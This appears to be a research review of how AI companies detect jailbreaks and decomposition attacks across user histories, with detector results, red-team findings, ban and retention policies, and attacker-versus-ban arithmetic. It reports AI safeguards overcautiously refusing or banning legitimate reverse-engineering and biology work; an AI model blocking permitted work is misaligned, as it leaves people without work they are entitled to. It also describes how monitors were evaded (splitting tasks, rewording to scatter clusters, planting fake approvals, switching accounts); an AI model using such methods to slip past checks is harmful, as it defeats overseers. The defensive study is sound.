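The defender is the company hosting the model. It can see all of a user's queries across separate conversations, as long as they come from one identifiable account. It succeeds if it flags the user before they finish the harmful task. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could switch accounts, but their test doesn't cover this.

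### Fifty questions that models refuse

To measure uplift, the researchers needed questions that were too hard for the weak model and that the hosted model would refuse. Existing tests didn't meet both conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The researchers therefore made their own questions in four steps:

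1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more dangerous ones on the same topics.
2. The researchers kept a question only if DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, which were willing to answer, all chose the same option. They treated agreement as a sign that the answer was correct.
3. They kept only questions that Claude Sonnet refused.
4. They kept only questions that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four runs out of five.

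This left 50 biology questions. The paper's main text starts from 4,800 candidates, of which 4,042 passed the agreement check and 1,227 also drew a refusal. An appendix instead describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, which yielded 57 questions before the researchers dropped the seven most similar. On either count, about 1% or less survived. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions, but the uplift on these was smaller, partly because models refused fewer of them.

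The new questions seem to measure skill in biology. Across ten models, scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for the WMDP biology questions was 0.11. Still, 50 is a small sample, and three models can agree on a wrong answer.

The researchers then attacked several hosted models, making at most 12 calls to the hosted model per question. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A refusal counts as a wrong answer.

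| Hosted model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Decomposition, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Decomposition had the largest advantage against GPT-5, which refused the most. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly but 48% of the smaller questions made from them. If stricter refusals push attackers towards decomposition, companies will have a greater need to detect it from a user's history.

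### How well a detector can judge one query

The study reports detection performance as the area under the curve (AUC). The curve shows the share of harmful queries a detector catches at each false-positive rate as its threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful query higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

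Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that anyone can download. Its AUC was 0.60 for decomposed questions, barely better than guessing, and 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the examples, which came from the same attack methods as the test examples, raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. Even under these favourable conditions, the detector ranked about a quarter of the decomposed pairs in the wrong order.

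The harmless queries were parts of ordinary WMDP questions, which models answer freely, so both groups were about hazardous subjects. This made the test demanding, since most queries to a real service would be easier to tell apart from an attack. However, GPT-4.1 had rewritten only the harmful questions, so a trained detector may have responded to GPT-4.1's style as well as to harm.

### Keeping each user's most suspicious queries

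A language model can judge a user from their most recent queries, but it can read only a limited number at once. Brown and colleagues assumed a limit of 30. This method worked when a large share of an attacker's queries were harmful, and failed when the attacker sent many harmless ones in between. If a user has sent 400 queries, of which four are harmful, the latest 30 would contain 0.3 harmful queries on average, so most checks would find nothing.

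Their own detector keeps the most suspicious queries instead, whenever the user sent them:

1. The trained version of Llama Guard scores each query.
2. The service stores the 30 highest-scoring queries in each user's history.
3. When a new query arrives, a language model reads the stored list, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If it decides that they are, the service refuses all their later requests.

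Brown and colleagues tested this by simulating users with 10 to 400 earlier queries each. Judging the stored list raised the AUC of the trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The researchers think the larger model gained more because it is better at reasoning over a list of examples.

Harmless queries still weaken this detector, because it examines only the queries that reach the list. An AUC of 0.76 means that, on average, 24% of harmless queries score higher than a harmful one. For the user with 400 queries, about 95 of the 396 harmless ones would score higher, so a typical harmful query would miss a list of 30, though more blatant ones would still make it.

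The researchers measured the damage by precision, the share of flags that are correct. They set the detector to catch 90% of the harmful cases and varied how rare harmful queries were:

| Share of queries that are harmful | Precision when judging single queries | Precision when judging the stored list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
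| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The stored list does far better once harmful queries are rare, but 81% to 87% of its flags are wrong. That might be good enough to choose accounts for a person to review, but not to ban them automatically. The paper's table calls this share a false-positive rate, but that term means the share of harmless users flagged.

The last row is also hard to interpret. If these users had at most 400 queries each, as in the main test, and 1 in 4,000 of the harmful users' queries was harmful, at least nine in ten of those users would have sent no harmful queries. A detector could hardly do better than chance at identifying them. The precision figures may therefore depend heavily on how many of the simulated users were harmful, and precision would be lower on a real service if attackers are rarer there.

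Brown and colleagues ran the same comparison on prompts from PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that rewrites a prompt after each failure. Again, judging the user worked better than judging each query. This is some evidence about retries, but the test didn't reproduce how a jailbreaker behaves over time, because the researchers limited PAIR to two rounds of rewriting and drew each simulated user's queries at random. The detector also sorts queries by score and doesn't use their order or timing, so it can't detect that a user reworded a request right after a refusal, or distinguish 20 flags in one minute from 20 in one year.

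### Monitors that follow one conversation

A monitor can also follow a conversation as it develops. Sun and colleagues, who studied unlinkable accounts, describe three designs:

- The monitor published with DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,641 tasks split into parts, adds up evidence over a dialogue and judges each new request in that light.
- TurnGate also reads the model's replies. It looks for the earliest reply that would complete a harmful capability, so that the service can withhold it.
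- Paranoid Monitors divides the work, so that keeping a record of the conversation is a separate job from judging it.

Sun and colleagues report that all three do well when the monitor sees the whole exchange in which the attacker collects the answers. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, that an ordinary monitor given the whole current conversation caught essentially every decomposition attack that stayed within one conversation, at modest false-positive rates.

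The monitors do much worse when requests from many users arrive mixed together. Sun and colleagues adapted the DecomposedHarm and Paranoid Monitors designs to a test in which the attacker sends each part of an attack through an account the service can't link to the others. Each monitor could block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces of code that the attacker wanted, and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. The DecomposedHarm version stopped about 2% of attacks, and the Paranoid Monitors version stopped none. Both could pick out requests for those pieces of code in ordinary traffic, with AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99, but they couldn't tell the attacker's requests from those of other people who wanted the same code.

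In an early version of this test, one monitor, the DecomposedHarm version, separated attack requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. Sun and colleagues then noticed that every harmless request began with the same 162 characters, left over from the way they had generated the data. When they deleted those characters, the AUC fell to 0.53. Any detector tested on synthetic traffic could have learned a similar clue.

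### TwinGate

Some detectors ignore accounts and search the recent requests of all users, much as Blacklight does for images. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one for decomposition attacks. It has to do more than look for near-copies, because the parts of a harmful task may have few words in common.

TwinGate therefore turns each request into two vectors, or lists of numbers. An unmodified language encoder produces *s*, which represents the request's literal meaning. A second encoder produces *z*, which represents what the request might be for. The researchers trained the second encoder to place the parts of one harmful task close to each other and to the original harmful request. They used harmless requests only as examples to push the harmful groups away from. When they also trained it to place related harmless requests close together, the detector performed much worse.

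For a new request *t*, TwinGate compares both vectors with those of every stored request *j*, using a product that is larger when two vectors are more alike:

1. If the largest *s*ₜ · *s*ⱼ exceeds a threshold, somebody has already asked nearly the same thing, and TwinGate repeats its earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, if the largest *z*ₜ · *z*ⱼ exceeds another threshold, TwinGate blocks the request.
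3. If neither applies, the request goes through.

TwinGate then adds the two vectors and the decision to the store. One close match is enough for a block. The researchers also tried waiting for more matches, while keeping the false-positive rate below 0.2%:

| Matches required | Harmful tasks interrupted | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
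| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

With one match, the attacker gets fewer than two answers on average before the first block. But a task counts as interrupted if TwinGate blocks any part of it, and the attacker might manage without that part or get it some other way. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block up to 2,000 of them. A harmless user loses one answer per wrong block, since TwinGate doesn't act on accounts.

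The researchers then ran an automated attacker that splits a task, sees which parts fail and tries other ways of splitting it. It succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. Rewriting every request with another model raised the attacker's success rate to about 16%. The rate reached 18% when the attacker had a complete copy of the detector and could calculate how to move each request away from those the detector had already blocked. More attempts made no meaningful difference in any of these cases.

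TwinGate gives the clearest sign in these studies that a query history can make retries work against the attacker. It stores failed attempts too, so each one adds to the group of requests around the harmful task and makes the next easier to recognise.

Image detectors looked just as strong until researchers used their rejections to guide attacks, so TwinGate needs testing by outsiders who want to break it. It has already done badly in one other test, in which Sun and colleagues ran the published version with unlinkable accounts. It stopped no attacks within the test's limits on false positives. Thresholds that met the limit for requests matching the attacker's, but not the limit for unrelated requests, blocked 43% to 63% of the unrelated ones. The two papers share a lead author, Bowen Sun. The most likely reason for the gap is the test material, since the later test used programming tasks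 and included harmless people asking for the same code as the attacker.

A shared store also has limited space, so it must delete old requests. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held six million requests, a number that a service receiving 1,000 a second would reach in 100 minutes. An attacker could wait to send each part of an attack until the store had deleted the earlier ones. To counter this, TwinGate merges similar old requests into one entry and keeps the entry as long as new requests match it. In a simulation with widely spaced attacks, it remained effective when the store had room for only a quarter of the traffic, but performance dropped noticeably at 15%.

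### Grouping requests across accounts

Davis Brown, the lead author of the 2025 study, also led the 2026 work on monitoring agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. The team first built an attack in which a weaker model worked on a hard hacking exercise by giving small, ordinary-looking jobs to several copies of GPT-5.2, none of which saw the whole task. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% this way. An ordinary monitor that read each conversation separately caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

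Their own monitor adds a second check:

1. The ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An encoder turns the conversation into a vector, and the monitor assigns it to the cluster of earlier conversations it most resembles, whichever accounts they came from. If nothing is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations and drops duplicates.
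4. A language model reads the top conversations in the cluster together if the new request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse at once, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set threshold. It then allows or refuses the new request.

Most requests never reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no delay. To test detection, the team hid attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

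| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The clustering monitor was better throughout and caught attacks up to 31% earlier, but it still made many mistakes. In a stream of 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a rate of 4.3% means refusals in about 1,170 harmless conversations. Attacks on a real service would be much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the researchers found that the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

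### Repeated jailbreak attempts

Six people then spent two months trying to get past the clustering monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names, and they could see the suspicion scores and the cluster each request went into. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters and delay the second check. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false positives. The team changed the monitor to compare each request with a group of related clusters and to show the language model only the most suspicious conversations.

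During the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the team hadn't designed for. In these, an attacker disguised a harmful request as routine code review or debugging. People who find wording that almost works tend to try variations on it, and they kept doing so after changing user names. The more related activity the monitor had seen in other sessions, the more often it flagged the next attempt. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens of history and then levelled off.

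The monitor also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which the attacker planted fake approvals to mislead the language model doing the second check. The team was improving the monitor while it collected these results. The testers worked in isolated copies of the system, so their attempts may have been easier to group than they would be among millions of strangers' requests.

This evidence about retries is encouraging because it comes from real people who changed their attacks in response to failure. It suggests that a company can recognise an attacker's habits even when the wording changes. The evidence is weaker for attackers who succeed within a few queries, because they leave few variants to compare.

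None of these detectors was designed for an automated search as long as UK AISI's. Such a search should be easier to notice than a person trying a few dozen ideas, because it triggers many flags. But none of the four studies tested a search on that scale, so we don't know how long detection would take or how many harmless users would be flagged along the way.

### How close the tests come to real traffic

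All four studies built their own streams of queries:

| Study | Attack queries | Harmless queries |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | Parts of 50 biology questions, and jailbreak prompts for the same questions | Parts of WMDP questions, assigned to simulated users |
| Sun and colleagues, *TwinGate* | Parts of 8,681 harmful requests from public safety tests | 603,842 single requests from public collections, and parts of 250,625 harmless tasks |
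| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Agents attempting hacking exercises | Recorded sessions of coding agents and web chat |
| Sun and colleagues, unlinkable accounts | Parts of 91 programming tasks | 11,393 requests for the same code, and 1.5 million ordinary requests |

The 1.5 million harmless queries include 1.2 million from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. But as Sun and colleagues point out, public collections don't reliably show which accounts belong to one person, or who combined the answers afterwards. Researchers who use them have to invent the accounts and much of the history that a detector is meant to judge. Only the companies that run the models have the real histories, and none of these studies ran on a company's live service.

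The best evidence from live traffic is a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations. They split the operation into small tasks that looked like routine security work, such as mapping a system or checking a password. Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts involved. The case shows that a company can find a decomposition attack in its records, but not how many similar campaigns Anthropic missed or how many harmless customers its methods would flag. Anthropic has also published Clio, a system that groups millions of conversation snippets and can reveal coordinated abuse, but Brown and colleagues note that it was published without measurements of how well it detects abuse.

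## What AI companies enforce and whom they block by mistake

OpenAI and Anthropic have real account histories, which academic researchers lack. Both companies publish their rules for closing accounts and describe selected cases, and Anthropic also reports how many accounts it bans. These publications explain the rules fairly well but include little information on how often the companies catch jailbreakers or close accounts by mistake.

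### Grounds for closing an account

Anthropic gives three main reasons for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from a place it doesn't serve, and breaking its terms of service. A jailbreaker would normally fall under the first. The word "repeated" suggests that one failed attempt is rarely enough for a ban, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts are. Publishing the number would tell attackers how many flagged queries they could send before being banned. The location rule is easier to apply because the company only has to work out where users are, without judging their intent.

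Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break the usage policy, and it can suspend an account instead of closing it. It doesn't promise to take these steps in order, so a serious violation could presumably lead straight to a ban. OpenAI's process for dangerous requests is more predictable, since the customer gets an email and usually has seven days to stop.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two sources of evidence, automated detection and user reports. User reports help with scams because victims see the result and can complain. Nobody outside the conversation sees a jailbreak attempt, so Anthropic depends almost entirely on automated detection to find jailbreaks.

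A ban or suspension can also affect people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, and members lose access through that organisation even if their own accounts are in good standing. They can ask for a review. Individuals who think Anthropic banned them wrongly have to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, and the company has warned that replies are slower than usual. Most can still export their data, although Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation.

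### How long companies keep flagged conversations

When a business customer deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. But if an automated check has flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the check's score for up to seven. The same limits apply to its consumer plans. OpenAI can keep records beyond its usual 30 days if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

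A company that keeps flagged text for two years could recognise a very slow attack. If a jailbreaker made only a few attempts a month, the older ones would drop out of an ordinary 30-day log, much as an attacker on an image classifier can wait for the detector's stored queries to be deleted, but any flagged attempts would still be on file. Anthropic's rules allow the company to search that file for slow attacks, though they don't show that it does.

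Agreements not to store data remove most of the query history. OpenAI acknowledges that its older checks under these agreements judge each interaction separately, so they may miss repeated probing of its safeguards.

Both companies have therefore limited these agreements for their strongest models:

- Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the 30-day rule for Mythos-class models has applied on every platform that offers them since 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic, a customer can't have zero data retention in any workspace where these models are available, and an investigation can extend the 30 days.
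- OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the exemption from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. Where it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. In another version, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted form and staff don't read it unless the law requires them to.

OpenAI's newer system, which runs automated checks on storage that the customer controls, could restore some of the history. The Stack reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was working on a similar system with more than 100 customers, but would probably keep the 30-day rule for Mythos-class models. To contest a decision under OpenAI's system, a customer has to investigate the alert and choose what to show OpenAI.

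### Ban counts and appeals

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day and nearly eight times the number for the previous six months. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The table shows the results of appeals in three of these periods. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from Anthropic.

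| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic doesn't break down its ban totals by reason, so they don't show how many people it banned for jailbreaking. They include accounts banned for being in unsupported countries or for any other violation. They also count accounts rather than people, and one person may hold many. Jailbreakers whose wording gets past the checks aren't counted, so a rise in bans could reflect better detection, more abuse, or a wave of automated sign-ups.

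Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse. The bans took place between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to build offensive tools such as malware. In 2025, Anthropic banned more than two million accounts in total. The 832 may not be every account it banned for cyber misuse, but the total is so much larger that most bans probably had other causes.

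OpenAI tends to describe bans case by case. The News International's *From dating scams to fake lawyers* summarises the company's February 2026 report on misuse, which covers a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men, accounts posing as law firms, and an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. The summary doesn't include a total number of bans. These accounts stood out because of how they used ChatGPT's answers, so the cases are little evidence of how OpenAI treats users who only try to get past a refusal.

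Appeal figures are the closest published measure of mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the total. This probably underestimates wrongful bans, since only about one in 29 banned accounts appealed. If the accounts that didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those that did, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. That is probably an overestimate, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal than someone running a thousand fake accounts. Appeals succeeded more often in 2026, which might mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them.

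### Biology users in Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. Such work is dual-use, meaning that the same results could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withholds the names of their institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgement of the risk.

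| Research | What Anthropic's biology classifier did | How the user had access |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests | Through a platform serving dozens of researchers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to the weakest models | Own account, from an unsupported region |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Let it through; Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour | Through a reseller with more than a dozen customers |
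| Collection of venom molecules, and software to improve them | Let most of it through | From an unsupported region |
| Redesign of several toxins | Let most of it through | From an unsupported region |

The chikungunya case is the only one that Anthropic describes as starting with a blocked query. Reviewers noticed that the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute and looked further. They found a platform that hid its users' location and sent their queries through a service with zero data retention. The classifier had already stopped the request, and the review added information about the people and accounts behind it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

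The venom and toxin researchers weren't jailbreaking. The classifier let most of their requests through because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass harm, not to judge new molecules that might become painkillers. Anthropic banned the researchers for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it didn't have to decide what they intended. Anthropic doesn't say whether it would have banned a scientist doing the same work in a supported country.

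Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. It describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential. A CNN report carried by Scripps News went further than Anthropic, describing all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity. The figure is not a count of bans or weapons projects.

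From these cases, Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell a harmful biologist from a harmless one. It wants to keep records, use information about accounts and institutions, and reserve the strongest biology help for users it has vetted. As a stopgap, Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including those from harmless biologists. A blocked query is less disruptive than a closed account, but the difference may be small for someone who works full-time in biology.

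### Evidence on detection delay

The September report gives no figure for detection delay, but several of its cases say how long the misuse lasted or how much the user managed to do:

- The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.
- The reseller in the orthopoxvirus case passed on tens of thousands of messages in a matter of days.
- One criminal group used an API key stolen from a customer for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.
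- A politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

These durations are a rough guide at best. Anthropic doesn't say when its software first flagged each user, or whether Anthropic or the owner disabled a stolen key. It also chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so the list probably leaves out users it caught on the first day and can't include those it never caught. OpenAI's seven days is the closest thing to a published figure, but it is a grace period that begins after detection.

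Some of the delay arose because the work looked ordinary. A buyer for Russian defence customers sent Claude price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, each mundane on its own. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller pieces. Both cases are examples of the decomposition problem, and a detector that acts only after requests are flagged will be slow to notice them.

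An account ban may come after the attacker already has what they wanted. One subscriber used Claude to design and build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped further help with the software but didn't affect its use, because the system runs on the agency's own computers with local models.

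### Restrictions on people examining their own devices

In autumn 2026, people using AI coding tools to reverse engineer their own electronics complained of refusals and bans. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished product works, often by turning its compiled program back into readable code. An owner might do this to remove advertisements from a television or revive a product that the maker no longer supports. An attacker looking for a way to break in takes many of the same steps.

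IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes complaints from users of both companies' tools. An X user called log4j claimed that OpenAI had banned them after they used Codex, its coding tool, on Samsung televisions. The reported reason was a violation of OpenAI's rules on cyber abuse. Users of Claude Code said on Reddit and Discord that it gave warnings or refused when they tried to decompile software. All of these claims come from the users themselves. The article finds no evidence that removing advertisements or tracking set off any restriction, though its headline might suggest that the companies were protecting advertisers.

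An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, confirmed part of the story on X. He said that users shouldn't lose their accounts simply for reverse-engineering devices, which Codex doesn't prohibit. He also said the blocks were largely accidental, a result of difficult decisions about where to draw safety boundaries, and that OpenAI was fixing them. His statement is good evidence that Codex was obstructing legitimate work, but it doesn't confirm what happened to log4j's account or show how many users lost theirs. As reported, it is also unclear whether "the blocks" meant refusals, bans or both. The statement doesn't explain the refusals by Claude Code, which another company makes.

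Matt Brown, a security consultant, similarly said that overcautious cyber safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and other models. He has used GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank. A company that drives such users away loses their business and can no longer see what they do next.

### Why most flags can be wrong

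Even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless users when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 harmless users, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

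(*d* × *A*) / (*d* × *A* + *f* × *H*)

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate, *A* the number of attackers and *H* the number of harmless accounts. Catching all 100 attackers would hardly change the result, since 100 of 1,100 flags is still only one in eleven. Lowering the false-positive rate makes much more difference:

| False-positive rate | Attackers flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
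|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | About 10 | 90% |

A company can block fewer harmless users by requiring two flags before it acts. If the two checks were independent, both would flag 81 of the 100 attackers but only about one harmless user.

A threshold helps much less when people's harmless work regularly resembles an attack, as it may for someone who spends weeks reverse-engineering their television's software. Suppose such people hold 200 of the harmless accounts, and the detector flags those accounts as often as it flags attackers. After two checks, 162 of them would still be on the list with the 81 attackers, so only one listed account in three would belong to an attacker. More checks wouldn't separate the two groups, because both keep doing whatever set off the detector.

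The remaining option is human review, in which a reviewer can read the conversations, look at who the customer is and ask what the work is for. If each case took 15 minutes, the original 1,090 flags would take about 270 hours, or a day's work for 34 people. At the same pace, Anthropic would have needed nearly 2,000 reviewers a day to examine the 63,000 accounts it banned daily in early 2026. Software presumably made most of those decisions, perhaps using simpler evidence such as location or a link to a known group of fake accounts.

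A company can slow an account down or filter it more strictly on weaker evidence than a ban requires, because those measures are easy to undo. An attacker can keep working while the company collects enough evidence for a ban.

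## How many attempts an attacker gets when access can be lost

A company that waits for more flags before banning an account protects harmless users, but it also gives an attacker more attempts. The arithmetic below shows how much those attempts help the attacker. Its probabilities and thresholds are invented, because companies don't say how often their checks flag a failed jailbreak or how many flags lead to a ban.

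### The chance of success on one account

With no penalty, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance per attempt. If a jailbreak works once in a thousand tries (*p* = 0.001), the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is about one in 22,000.

Now suppose the service closes the account at the *k*-th flag. Each attempt can end in one of three ways:

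- It works, with probability *p*.
- It fails and the service flags it, with probability *f*.
- It fails and the service doesn't notice, with probability 1 − *p* − *f*.

An unnoticed failure costs the attacker a query but changes nothing else, so the calculation can skip it. Of the remaining attempts, a share *f*/(*p* + *f*) are flags. The attacker loses the account empty-handed only if *k* flags arrive before the first success, which has probability (*f*/(*p* + *f*))^*k*. Therefore

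chance of success before losing the account = 1 − (*f*/(*p* + *f*))^*k*

Let *p* = 0.001, *f* = 0.5 and *k* = 10. The fraction is 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998, and its tenth power is about 0.98, so the attacker has about a 2% chance of success per account. An attacker who keeps replacing closed accounts needs 51 on average. Half of such attackers would succeed within 35 accounts, and one in ten would need more than 115.

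If the service flags only one attempt in 20 (*f* = 0.05), the chance of success per account rises to about 18%, and the attacker needs five or six accounts on average. The table shows other combinations for the same jailbreak.

| Account closes at | Half of attempts flagged | One in 20 flagged | One in 200 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| Tenth flag | 2% | 18% | 84% |
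| Fiftieth flag | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A company with a good detector can wait for more flags before closing an account. A company that closes accounts at the fiftieth flag, using a check that catches half of all attempts, stops more attackers than one that closes them at the tenth flag, using a check that catches one in 20. The first company would also ban fewer harmless users, provided that its better check didn't flag them more often.

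Only the ratio of *p* to *f* affects the result, so making a jailbreak ten times more likely to work helps the attacker as much as making the check flag a tenth as many attempts.

Bans don't change the average number of attempts the attacker needs, which is 1/*p*, or 1,000 in this example. Those attempts produce *f*/*p* = 500 flags on average, so at ten flags per account the attacker uses up about 50 accounts. The number of accounts is roughly *f*/(*k* × *p*) when the chance of success per account is small.

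By the same reasoning, an attacker can expect *k* × *p*/*f* answers from one account before losing it. During the search above, that is 0.02 answers. If the attacker then finds a wording that works half the time and draws a flag once in 100 attempts, one account yields 500 answers on average under the same ten-flag rule. A threshold that makes an attacker lose many accounts during the search can therefore do very little once the search is over.

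### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that *p* and *f* stay constant, that flags never expire, and that the service acts immediately at the *k*-th flag. It also leaves out flags on successful attempts, which don't matter to an attacker who needs only one answer.

Expiring flags help the attacker less than one might expect. Suppose flags lapse after 30 days and the attacker always stops at nine. With *f* = 0.5, they can make about 18 attempts every 30 days, so 1,000 attempts would take more than four and a half years. With *f* = 0.05, 1,000 attempts would take less than six months. In both cases, the attacker would have to know the threshold.

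The other assumptions matter more.

### Attempts made before the service reacts

A service that reviews its logs later gives the attacker extra attempts:

free attempts = rate limit × detection delay

An attacker who makes 60 attempts a minute and loses the account after one day gets 60 × 1,440 = 86,400 attempts. If one in a thousand works, the attacker gets about 86 answers.

Adding the delay to the earlier formula shows how quickly it undoes the benefit of a ban. If the attacker can make *M* more attempts after the *k*-th flag, the chance of success on the account becomes

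1 − (*f*/(*p* + *f*))^*k* × (1 − *p*)^*M*

The table uses *p* = 0.001, *f* = 0.5 and *k* = 10 again, with 60 attempts a minute.

| Delay after the tenth flag | Extra attempts | Chance of success on one account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% |
| 1 minute | 60 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 46% |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 97% |
| 1 day | 86,400 | Almost 100% |

To keep the chance below 10%, the company has to act within about 85 attempts of the tenth flag, or less than a minute and a half at this speed. An hourly review may therefore be good enough against people who type by hand but too slow to help against software.

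The company can also slow the account down at the tenth flag and decide later whether to ban it. A limit of one attempt a minute allows 60 more attempts during an hour's review instead of 3,600, and the chance of success stays at 8%.

The calculation assumes that the service keeps answering normally during the delay. OpenAI's usual seven-day period for dangerous requests is longer than any delay in the table, but the organisation gets errors during that period, so the attacker can't count on seven days of normal answers.

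### A rate limit without a ban

A rate limit alone delays an attacker's success but doesn't make it less likely. The search that Davies and colleagues ran against Anthropic's classifiers used about 660,000 queries, which would take about 7.6 days at 60 a minute. At that rate, a jailbreak that works once in a thousand tries would take about 17 minutes on average.

To make the longer search take a year, the company would have to cap the account at about 1.3 queries a minute. That would be enough for a person chatting most of the time, but few businesses could work within it. Caps also apply to each account separately, so an attacker sending 60 queries a minute from each of ten accounts that the service hasn't linked would finish in 18 hours.

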